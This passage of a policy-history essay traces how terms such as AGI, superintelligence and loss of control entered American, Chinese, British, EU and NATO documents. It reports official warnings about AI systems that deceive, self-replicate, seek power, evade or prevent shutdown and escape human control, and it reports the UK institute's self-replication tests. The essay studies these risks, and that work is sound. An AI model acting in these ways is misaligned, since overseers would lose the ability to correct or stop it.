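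Kratsios could propose replacing the old name in federal law while keeping its scope, so the statutory term Super Intelligence would also cover spam filters. Or he could set a threshold of ability. That would bring the legal term closer to Bostrom's, but agencies would still have websites, offices and contracts named for Super Intelligence when most of their software didn't meet the definition. Wiley Rein's lawyers expected him to build on his September 23 speech to the UN Security Council, which emphasized economic growth, scientific discovery and American competitiveness, none of which requires a threshold.

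Only Congress can enact either version. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, predicted on December 1 that Congress would not adopt the president's usage. He expected it to reserve the term for a leading language model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence."

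## The same terms in Chinese, British and European documents

Outside the United States, officials seldom describe AGI or superintelligence as a race their country must win. Chinese standards writers, British ministers and European regulators have mostly treated very capable AI as something people might fail to control, or that criminals and terrorists might misuse. Military writers have mostly focused on narrower systems. English readers can also mistake two Chinese terms, "battlefield singularity" and the usual word for AGI, for signs of an American-style race in texts that may not describe one.

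### Battlefield singularity

On March 18, 2016, three days after Google's AlphaGo finished its match against Lee Sedol, a Chinese military website published an article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. Chen expected war to approach a "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for humans to follow. English readers usually know the idea from *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security. In Kania's summary, commanders would move from being "in the loop", where they approve each decision, to being "on the loop", where they keep final authority over machines that do most of the fighting.

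A ship's missile defense shows how this could happen without a very intelligent machine. Suppose radar detects a missile 30 kilometers away, and the ship's system needs 10 seconds to track it and fire:

time left for a person = distance / speed of missile − machine's time

With the same ship's computer, an officer has 20 seconds to decide if the missile travels at 1 kilometer a second, 5 seconds if it travels at 2, and no time if it travels at 3.

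Vinge's singularity begins when something more intelligent than people drives progress, whereas Chen's could arrive with narrow AI, which is what Kania means by "AI" throughout the study. Chen's singularity involves a limited loss of control, which commanders accept because the enemy is fast.

There is little evidence that many Chinese officers thought this way. Kania attributes the idea to "certain PLA thinkers", meaning members of the People's Liberation Army, but all three endnotes for the main passage on it cite Chen's article. Kania also found no formal PLA strategy for AI at the time.

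The phrase came from a Chinese officer, but the ideas behind it may be partly American. PLA writers had followed the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy closely and, according to Kania, had taken most of their concepts for combining people and machines from American writing. In July 2017 the retired American general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain described a similar acceleration as "hyperwar". Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Kania's study, later used "singularity" for it in a book excerpted as *Hyperwar*.

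Chinese officers also use "singularity" in something closer to Vinge's sense. Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese colonel, reviewed about 370 articles on military theory that the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, published in 2023. Of these, 132 discussed the military use of AI. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) reported that some writers thought AI could approach human intelligence but not surpass it until a "technological singularity" arrived. Takagi also reported a prediction that AI in future wars would upgrade itself at high speed, with results that existing theories of war could not explain. This is close to recursive self-improvement, but "upgrade" could also mean learning better tactics during a battle.

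### A Chinese term with two translations

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 contains a short clause that translators render differently. *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), a report on the draft plan from the state news agency Xinhua, says China will explore "development paths of artificial general intelligence". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* translates the term as "general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term is tongyong rengong zhineng (通用人工智能). Its last two words mean "artificial intelligence", and the first can mean either "general" or "general-purpose".

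If the term means AGI, the clause makes human-level AI a subject of national planning, and an American who already believes the two countries are in a race will take it as confirmation. If it means general-purpose AI, China wants systems that can do many kinds of work, as chatbots already do. The surrounding text fits the second reading at least as well. The same sentence encourages work on AI agents, robots and systems that combine several kinds of data, and the next sentence calls for both general-purpose language models and models for particular industries.

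The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* called the clause concerning. When another participant explained the phrase's second meaning, the poster replied, "Certainly changes things." A participant later called the phrase ambiguous and expected misunderstandings in both directions.

The same problem arose in April 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, first endorsed the development of tongyong rengong zhineng. The South China Morning Post translated the term as "AGI". Fynn Heide, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, chose "general artificial intelligence" in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. Heide also cited a definition from the state-run Economic Daily, which described AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". A chatbot that only responds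 to questions would not meet this definition, but a system could meet it without matching human abilities.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at CSET, think others overstate the distinction. They told Mercy Kuo in the interview *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence* that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. They traced the Chinese term to the researcher Pei Wang, who proposed it for the concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel called AGI. This establishes what Wang meant, but a planner may use the term more loosely. The meaning is clear when a document prints "AGI" beside the Chinese, but the clause in the five-year plan does not include the English abbreviation.

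Analysts therefore disagree about Chinese aims partly because they disagree about the term AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argued in October 2025 that AGI had become an explicit policy goal. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified at the same House hearing as Mahmood, said there that Chinese policymakers were aiming to use AI rather than to achieve AGI. Helen Toner noted in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, that the official account of an April 2025 Politburo session on AI mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence.

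In the plan, China promises only to "explore" paths, and that verb is better evidence of its priorities than the noun. By contrast, its "AI+" program of August 2025 set adoption targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Chan's view fits these published priorities better, though they cannot rule out a secret military program.

Translation can also add the word "decisive". In Jamestown's translation, Xi Jinping urges the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". The Chinese phrase means roughly "seize the initiative and win the advantage" and contains no word for "decisive". Xi was talking about competition, but only the English version resembles Bostrom's term, "decisive strategic advantage".

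### An army newspaper on AGI

One Chinese military text is clearly about AGI. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), published in PLA Daily on January 21, 2025, writes out the Chinese term once and then uses the English letters "AGI". An editor's note to the article explains AGI as intelligence on par with that of humans.

Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng both worked at China's National Defense University. Hu, who had held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. According to Kania, he had researched AI as a visiting scholar at the University of California in the late 1980s.

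Rong and Hu accepted that AGI might prevent some wars by reducing miscalculation, but they thought it might also make leaders overconfident. They also thought its advantage in attack would make striking first the best defense. They saw a dilemma in using AGI as a deterrent, because it frightens an enemy much less if people keep the authority to fire, but handing over that authority lets a machine decide who lives and dies. They also cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he knew of no case of something less intelligent controlling something more intelligent.

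The article ends by calling for ways to cooperate with AGI and to guard against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike". Rong and Hu feared both AGI itself and a rival that had it, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did in *Superintelligence Strategy* two months later. Rong and Hu expected AGI to speed up science and to evolve continuously, but they did not argue that it would design better AI. They named Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, among others, which suggests that the older ideas reached them through well-known public figures, much as those ideas had reached JASON through the press.

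The article was an essay on page 7, and its English translator found no visible follow-up, so treating it as PLA doctrine would be a mistake. More recently, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) found many PLA decision-makers starting to recognize that integrating AI into their forces would be hard and might create new weaknesses.

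### Loss of control in China's safety frameworks

The clearest Chinese warning about loss of control comes from TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee. In September 2024 it released *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, which is guidance rather than law. One clause, on AI becoming uncontrollable in the future, describes systems that acquire outside resources on their own, copy themselves, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presents this as the extreme case in a list that also includes job losses and students who lose their creativity by relying on AI.

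Version 2.0, which TC260 released on September 15, 2025, made the warning more dramatic. China Daily (2025) reported the committee's view that nobody can rule out AI becoming self-aware and trying to break free of human control. The revised clause also includes the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence beyond what people expect. This describes a fast takeoff without using the term, but the clause doesn't give a cause, such as self-improvement.

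In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) took the revision as a sign that Chinese technical experts and policy advisers were growing more concerned about loss of control. The committee made preventing loss of control a governing principle. According to a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, version 2.0 also sorts risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, based partly on a system's "level of intelligence". Officials could use that scale to impose stricter rules on more capable systems.

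TC260 had come closer to mentioning self-improvement in an earlier document, its 2024 security requirements for generative AI. There, as quoted by Wasil and Durgin, it told companies to be cautious with models that could "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". But a system that can modify itself may not be able to improve itself, let alone do so repeatedly.

These documents are probably linked to the international literature on AI risk. Their distinctive combination of resource acquisition, self-copying and power-seeking closely matches the drives that Omohundro described in 2008 and Bengio discussed before the Senate. The documents add self-awareness, although neither Bostrom's argument nor Russell's requires a machine to be conscious.

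Chinese companies discuss self-improvement more openly than these official documents. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Z.ai, on a system that acts in the world, learns from the results and modifies its own model. That system learns from physical experience, whereas Aschenbrenner's automated researchers could do all their work on a computer.

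Individual Chinese scientists in Wasil and Durgin's collection gave warnings much like those in the Senate testimony. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences suggested that a future superintelligence might see people as people see ants, and Fang Binxing of Guangzhou University worried about machines harming people to protect their own survival. TC260's requirements also list content that violates "core Socialist values" among the main risks. The committee was worried about the Party losing control of what people read, as well as about machines escaping human control. Wasil and Durgin's collection shows that fears of extreme risk existed in both countries, but not how common they were.

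TC260's warnings about uncontrollable AI do not name a country that should win, unlike the US-China Commission's recommendation on AGI, partly because the two are different kinds of document. It would be fairer to compare TC260 with NIST, which also writes standards, and the Commission with Xi, who also wants his country to gain an advantage.

### Britain from Bletchley to Burnham

The British government took AGI seriously before the American government did. Its National AI Strategy of September 2021 said that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. A "non-aligned" machine is one whose goals differ from people's, so the danger comes from the system. Six months earlier, the American National Security Commission on AI had concentrated on China.

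On October 26, 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak warned that in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely through what people sometimes call "super intelligence". He quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction that Russell, Bengio and Amodei had signed, so the link to the AI risk community is documented. He also told the public that this was not a risk to lose sleep over.

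The government published its papers on frontier AI that week. A discussion paper described two ways of losing control: people might gradually hand decisions to systems with the wrong goals, or systems might actively work to reduce human control. The first could happen without rebellion or superintelligence. In a companion paper, the Government Office for Science judged that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat, but noted that many experts thought one very unlikely. It listed self-improvement, autonomy and evading shutdown among the abilities that could make such a threat more likely. Harrigan's later amendment also treated self-improvement as one item on a list.

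The following week, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They met at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking center where Good had worked, but the setting is a coincidence and not evidence of borrowed vocabulary. The declaration refers to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This covers risks from people who misuse AI and from the systems themselves but leaves out rival states, which is understandable in a text that rivals had to sign. The declaration does not mention AGI, superintelligence or self-improvement.

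Britain also created an AI Safety Institute, which tested models for dangerous abilities and studied whether people could lose control of them. On February 14, 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The announcement emphasized chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve people misusing AI. But the renaming changed the institute's public emphasis more than its research. In July the institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control. That December it reported that models' success rate in its tests of self-replication skills had risen from 5 percent to 60 percent in two years. The tests were simplified, and the institute did not conclude that models could spread on their own in the real world.

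The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 calls for AI in a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons, so that a satellite could find a target and a drone could destroy it. It also proposes a fund for military AI and expects Britain to compete with Russia and other states that are adopting the same technology. None of its 62 recommendations deals with AI that improves itself. The review is much closer to Chen's discussion of the battlefield than to Sunak's speech, since the main purpose it gives for AI is to make decisions faster than an enemy can.

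AI self-improvement became a central concern of British policy on November 30, 2026, when Andy Burnham warned in a speech that a tipping point might be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. He was describing AI that does research autonomously, rather than AI that writes code under supervision. The Prime Minister's Office published the speech as "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI". Burnham asked nations to agree that people must always keep control, and planned to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

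Sunak had called loss of control an unlikely extreme. Three years later, Burnham treated one of its possible causes as near. He had more evidence, because AI companies had begun to report how much of their research their models led. But the compact is still a proposal. Business Quarter reported in "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation" (December 2026) that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill, so the speech has not yet created any new legal duties for companies.

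### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union has gone further in turning these terms into duties. Its AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose models and imposes extra obligations for those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, falls into this category. Its introductory text cites "international approaches" and then repeats the Bletchley phrase about misuse and control nearly word for word, so the phrase is almost certainly borrowed. The same text also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models.

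The code of practice, published on July 10, 2025, explains how companies can meet those legal obligations, though signing it is voluntary. The code names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible sources of this risk, including self-improvement, deception, power-seeking and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems".

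The code contains the most direct official treatment of recursive self-improvement in Europe, although it does not use that term. It connects AI that builds AI to loss of control, whereas the American memorandum of 2024 connected it to the spread of dangerous abilities. The code's definition is also broader than the clause in Biden's order, which covered only evasion through deception.

Automated research nevertheless lost some prominence during drafting. The first draft, in November 2024, listed the use of models to automate AI research as a separate systemic risk because it could greatly speed up development. The final code lists it as a capability for companies to consider when they identify risks and as a possible source of loss of control. A company can therefore treat faster research as acceptable if it can show that people remain in charge. People who worry mainly about takeoff consider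 speed itself a danger, even if nobody loses control of a particular model.

### NATO and the holder of the danger

NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 is mostly about adopting AI faster. The alliance publishes only a summary, which discusses generative AI, shared testing, disinformation and hostile uses of AI. The summary does not mention superintelligence or AI that improves itself. The full strategy may discuss these topics, but their absence from the summary shows that the allies chose not to emphasize them in public.

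NATO members have agreed since 2021 that military AI should be "governable", which includes being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This covers a faulty targeting program, but a system that anticipates the shutdown and prevents it, as Bengio feared, would require more than the ability to turn it off.

| Document | Closest term | Holder of the danger | AI that improves AI |
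|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Issues of control | A system or a misuser | Not mentioned |
| NATO strategy summary, 2024 | Governability | Mainly hostile states and other misusers | Not mentioned |
| PLA Daily article, 2025 | AGI | A system or a rival state | Not mentioned |
| British defense review, 2025 | None | A rival state | Not mentioned |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Loss of control | A system or a misuser | A source of loss of control |
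| TC260 framework 2.0, 2025 | Sudden leap in intelligence | A system or a misuser | No cause given for the leap |
| Burnham's speech, 2026 | AI that improves itself | A system | The central warning |

Whom or what a document treats as the threat depends more on the kind of institution that wrote it than on the country. Regulators and standards bodies in Beijing and Brussels worry about AI systems and the people who misuse them, while defense planners in London and at NATO worry mainly about other states. The article by Rong and Hu is the exception. Like American writing, it combines AGI and a rival's attack in one argument. The American documents stand out because an official commission went further and recommended a national program to acquire AGI first.

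Governments that use these terms differently would have to agree to Burnham's compact. If its English text limited "artificial general intelligence" and its Chinese text used *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a Chinese official could reasonably read the limit as covering every general-purpose chatbot, while a British official might think it covered no existing system. A limit on systems that design and train their successors without human direction would be much easier to translate.

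## Who carried the terms into government, and what explains their spread

Officials in Washington encountered the vocabulary of AI risk through at least five routes: agency-commissioned studies, expert witnesses, staff fellowships, company papers written for security readers, and people who moved between AI companies, think tanks and government. Each route has at least one documented case. But encountering an idea does not prove that an official adopted it, and AI progress and the rivalry with China could have produced many of the same documents.

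Some of the terms came in through commissioned studies, such as the one Gladstone AI produced for the State Department, which warned of extinction in its 2024 report. Sometimes the client already had the idea, as when the Pentagon asked JASON about AGI in 2016 and cited the previous year's open letter on AI in its request. Among witnesses, Stuart Russell left the clearest trace, a footnote citing Bostrom's book in the record of a Senate hearing.

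### Fellows in congressional offices

In October 2023 Politico reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the foundation's money. Lazzaro (2023) summarized the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, each had such a fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that this network of fellows would draw Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner.

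The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the main fellowship program. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that fellows receive about ten weeks of part-time training, that fellows and host offices choose each other, and that Horizon pays for one or two years of work. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year. Open Philanthropy had incubated the program and given almost $3 million for the 2022 class, but Zwetsloot described the relationship as hands-off. He also said that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes.

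Horizon had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats when the Washington Examiner published *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. A person close to the institute told the newspaper that the fellows disagree about AI, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight still saw a conflict of interest, because fellows can work on policies that matter to their funders.

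Several offices that hosted fellows later used the terms. Rounds introduced the bill for an AGI committee at the Pentagon, Blumenthal co-sponsored one that defines artificial superintelligence, and Jim Banks asked the Pentagon about "recursive improvement". Fellows may have influenced the bills and the question, but no published evidence shows that a fellow drafted any of them.

The overlap could also arise without influence, because senators who care about AI are more likely to want an AI fellow. Suppose 20 of the 100 Senate offices care about AI and 10 of them take a fellow, while only 4 of the other 80 do. Suppose also that 60 percent of the interested offices and 5 percent of the others use the new terms, whether or not they have a fellow. The terms would still appear in about 44 percent of the offices with fellows and only 11 percent of those without. Drafts, emails or a comparison of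 the same office before and after a fellow arrived would be much better evidence of influence.

Horizon is also not the only such program or the largest. TechCongress had placed 130 technologists on Capitol Hill, and 30 had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Private money for government staff also did not come only from people worried about superintelligence. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) discusses a report that Eric Schmidt's philanthropic initiative had indirectly paid the chief of staff of the White House science office.

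### From Oxford to the White House

Jason Matheny's career connects Bostrom's institute to the White House. According to the introduction to his talk *Government-driven science and technology*, Matheny worked on existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. He later ran IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. According to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), which he supplied for a congressional hearing, he next served as founding director of CSET, led White House policy on technology and national security, and became president of RAND in July 2022.

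The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes documents showing that Matheny brought Ben Buchanan from CSET to the White House to work on AI policy. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed it monthly. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Buchanan replied that he had obeyed the law and the ethics requirements and had taken direction only from Biden and senior White House officials. He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

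These moves show that people who knew the literature held senior posts. Matheny also wanted that kind of influence. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI* quotes a 2017 speech in which he told effective altruists that even "fairly junior positions" in government can "wield incredible influence". But the policy most closely associated with Buchanan, restricting chip exports, did not use Bostrom's terms, and its supporters could justify it as ordinary military competition.

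People also moved from government toward AI research. Jim Mitre brought a defense planner's questions to AGI, a subject that civilians had developed. He had been executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, and later co-wrote RAND's paper on five hard problems of AGI.

### RAND and the order of October 2023

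In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped write Biden's executive order on AI. It said a senior RAND scientist and colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section with the reporting rules. RAND's spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), recounted the report in a letter demanding documents from Matheny.

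RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that its researchers had provided expertise when policymakers asked for it. This is compatible with what Matheny reportedly told an internal meeting in October 2023, that RAND's analyses had "informed" a coming executive action. The remaining dispute is over how much of the text RAND wrote, which the drafts would settle.

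Cruz also argued that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, who ran a RAND center, had made to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023. Biden signed the order less than six weeks later. If RAND was already advising the White House, Alstott may have been recommending in public what his colleagues were recommending in private. The match is therefore only weak evidence that his testimony influenced the order, though it is good evidence of shared ideas. Cruz's letter is also partisan, and much of it accuses RAND of helping the administration censor Americans.

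The order mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Even if Politico was entirely right about RAND's influence, RAND contributed a concern about dangerous models and a way to measure them, but not the philosophical vocabulary. RAND's own language has varied. Its fundraising page, *We must govern emerging technologies and guard against existential risks*, applies "existential risks" to technologies including AI, but its spokesperson told Fox News that AI as an "existential threat" is "not the lens" through which RAND approaches the subject.

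### OpenAI writes for security readers

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, was addressed to national security leaders and drew on interviews with some of them. It cited *Situational Awareness* for the idea that a nation with a small initial lead might gain a "decisive advantage", and *Superintelligence Strategy* for the argument that rivals would find that prospect unacceptable. The paper shows that the terms had moved from the AI debate into a company's advice for security officials, but not whether any official adopted them.

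Pruet and colleagues ask how much national power depends on computing power. If capability rises gradually with resources, a country that is behind has little reason to attack the leader, because it can tolerate being behind. If capability jumps at some threshold, that country may prefer attacking to being left defenseless later. The researchers also describe an intermediate case in which AI is extraordinary at a few things, such as hacking, and ordinary at others.

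One proposal is to measure a country's "National Inference Compute", the sustained rate at which it can run models of a given quality, and how long it would need to redirect its chips in an emergency. A country with more chips overall could still do worse in a crisis if it took months to make them available to the government. These measures are more useful to a planner than the phrase "decisive advantage", but they also make companies with large data centers, including OpenAI, look more important to national security.

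### Three explanations

One explanation is that organized advocates brought the terms into government. A small community had defined the terms, argued about them for years and obtained money to train people to explain them. When legislators suddenly needed help with AI in 2023, the community's experts were ready. If this explanation is right, the terms should appear in government offices after the community's funding and staff reach them, with the community's definitions and its emphasis on loss of control.

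The record fits this order fairly well for Congress between 2023 and 2025, but less well elsewhere. The White House discussed an intelligence explosion in 2016, before CSET or Horizon existed, and Major Hopkins found his sources by reading. Advocates have also lost control of how the words are used. The term "superintelligence" has been applied to spam filters, a use that few people worried about superintelligence would have chosen.

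A second explanation is that AI systems improved until officials needed the terms. An adviser in 2016 could reasonably set AGI aside, because no machine could do much outside a narrow task. By 2026 companies were measuring how much of their research their models led, and a legislator who wanted to regulate this needed a name for it. If this explanation is right, official interest should follow surprising AI results, cross party lines and appear in several countries at about the same time, and official definitions should become more specific.

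Progress in AI explains much of the record. The Senate hearings followed ChatGPT within months, and bills about self-improving AI followed reports of models doing AI research. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes White House meetings about Anthropic's Mythos model before the order of June 2026. Those officials were responding to a capability that worried them, and they wrote about that capability. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) describes the order as "a cybersecurity measure" on its face. But progress does not explain Britain's concern about "non-aligned" AGI in 2021 or the Dutch study of 2017, which both came before any very general system.

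The third explanation is that competition with China favored language that raised the stakes. Officials who ask for money to keep pace with a rival have a stronger case if they say the winner may dominate the century. If so, strong terms should follow alarming news about China, appear first among people who work on China, and come to describe a state's advantage rather than a machine's. Their definitions should also become looser, because an exact definition might show that the prize is further away than the speaker suggests.

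Rivalry explains the US-China Commission's AGI recommendation better than anything in the technical literature, and it explains why writers so often came to name a country as the holder of a decisive advantage. However, rivalry was already intense from 2017 to 2022, when most American documents about it did not use the terms AGI or superintelligence. The 2025 AI Action Plan was about winning a race but used neither term. Chinese standards writers and European regulators adopted the language of losing control without saying that their own side had to win.

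Dates alone cannot decide between the explanations, because most official uses came after all three possible causes.

| Official use | Earlier advocacy | Earlier AI progress | Earlier rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's questions to JASON, 2016 | Open letter on AI, 2015 | Deep learning's success with images and speech | Third Offset Strategy, 2014 |
| Senate hearing on loss of control, July 2023 | Statement on extinction, May 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Chip controls, 2022 |
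| Commission's AGI recommendation, November 2024 | *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | Stronger general-purpose models | Chip controls, 2022 |
| Section 1535, December 2025 | Support from outside groups | AI agents that write software | DeepSeek's model, January 2025 |

The causes are easier to separate in cases where one was present without another. Few of the terms appeared during the years when there was rivalry but general-purpose AI was weak, which suggests that rivalry was not enough. RAND had access to the White House, but the resulting rules did not use the terms, so access was not enough either. Progress in AI probably explains the timing best. Advocacy explains where many of the definitions and witnesses came from, and rivalry explains why American documents so often described the advantage as belonging to a state.

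### Does security language make AI less safe?

International relations scholars call this kind of change securitization, the political process by which an issue comes to be treated as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) applies the theory to AGI. Describing something as a threat to survival is an attempt at securitization, which succeeds if the audience accepts the claim. Max's example is the American effort to persuade Europeans that Chinese AI hardware endangers them, a claim that has to compete with their ordinary commercial experience of using it.

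By this test, Washington has only partly securitized AGI. The Commission proposed an exceptional measure, a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but Congress created a committee and set a reporting deadline. Biden did issue an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies, but Trump revoked it.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge gave an early warning about the consequences of such language in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which distinguished three dangers. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, by making cooperation look naive. An actual race can encourage competitors to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict. If somebody wins, the victory may concentrate power among very few people. They urged researchers to describe AI development in ways that encourage cooperation.

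The "missile gap" shows that the first danger in the 2018 warning is realistic. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States expanded its own forces partly in response. The gap turned out to favor the United States. But staying silent about a rival's program can also be dangerous if the program is real. The warning is strongest against unverified claims of a race.

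Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and some AI safety groups use a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to justify lower safety standards for military AI. They also object that the field has borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from engineering but dropped the demanding methods behind them.

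They draw a contrast with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. During a real arms race, Starr developed methods for deciding how much risk a new technology may impose. In his view, experts in a democracy estimate the risk and the public's representatives decide whether to accept it. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people a year.

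Some risks discussed in the superintelligence debate are far above Starr's limit. *Superintelligence Strategy* warned that leaders might accept a risk above 10 percent rather than lose a race. If a program carried a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade, each person's risk would be about 1 percent a year, or a hundred times that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West consider such existential risks speculative, but people who take them seriously have even more reason to insist on Starr's procedure.

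The charge fits Defense Secretary Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", but it poorly describes Bengio and Russell, who both asked the Senate for licenses and stricter controls that would have raised the threshold for releasing a model. Khlaaf and Myers West are right that fear of a rival can weaken safety standards. They are less convincing when they treat the companies, the military and the safety researchers as if all three wanted the same thing.

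### The case for planning anyway

Officials have to make decisions now that will still matter in the 2080s. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, before the last of the new Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment, the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. That is more than planners might expect by the time that submarine retires. The United States relies on submarines to survive a nuclear attack and strike back, so an error here could have very serious consequences.

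An official who assumes that science will continue at its usual pace may feel cautious, but this is also a prediction, and it is the dangerous one if AI does speed up research. The expected benefit of preparing for an unlikely event is

benefit = chance of the event × reduction from planning × loss

Suppose an AI disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year and would cost $1 trillion. If planning reduced that chance to 0.99 percent, it would be worth $100 million a year, a little more than the $84 million that Fist and colleagues wanted for the government's AI testing center. People can accept this argument without believing that superintelligence is near.

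The case for planning does require that the planning make the event less likely. Testing models and protecting command networks probably do that. A crash program to build AGI might make the event more likely, by shortening the time available for safety work or provoking a rival, so the case for planning does not by itself justify racing.

RAND's recent work shows that security institutions can study these dangers without framing everything as a race. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 experts on how to prevent catastrophes, including cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of human control. In the RAND interview *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), researcher Sella Nevo calls cyberattacks the most imminent risk, "even if it's not the worst-case scenario". Nevo also says RAND's AI center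 brings together technologists, policymakers and the national security community, so it both provides expertise and helps terms spread.

### What the text studies measured

For *Methodology, Legend, and Rhetoric* (2021), Rebecca Eynon and Erin Young interviewed 34 people from universities, companies and policy organizations and analyzed documents about AI in lifelong learning. Academics tended to treat AI as a method, industry as something closer to a legend, and policymakers as rhetoric about the future. Eynon and Young concluded that commercial practice had the most power over how AI developed in education. This supports the idea that one word can mean different things to different groups, but the study covered education, so its findings may not apply to the Pentagon.

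In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) studied 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. He coded sentences for signs of excessive trust in technology, such as the promise of a utopian future, and for signs of skepticism. He then scored each text by subtracting the skeptical material from the trusting material, and separately by how evenly it was divided between the two. Views varied widely, and they became more polarized and generally more enthusiastic after ChatGPT appeared. Executives often mentioned a risk just before proposing more technology as the remedy. The sample averages fewer than two texts a year, so a few unusual essays could account for much of the trend.

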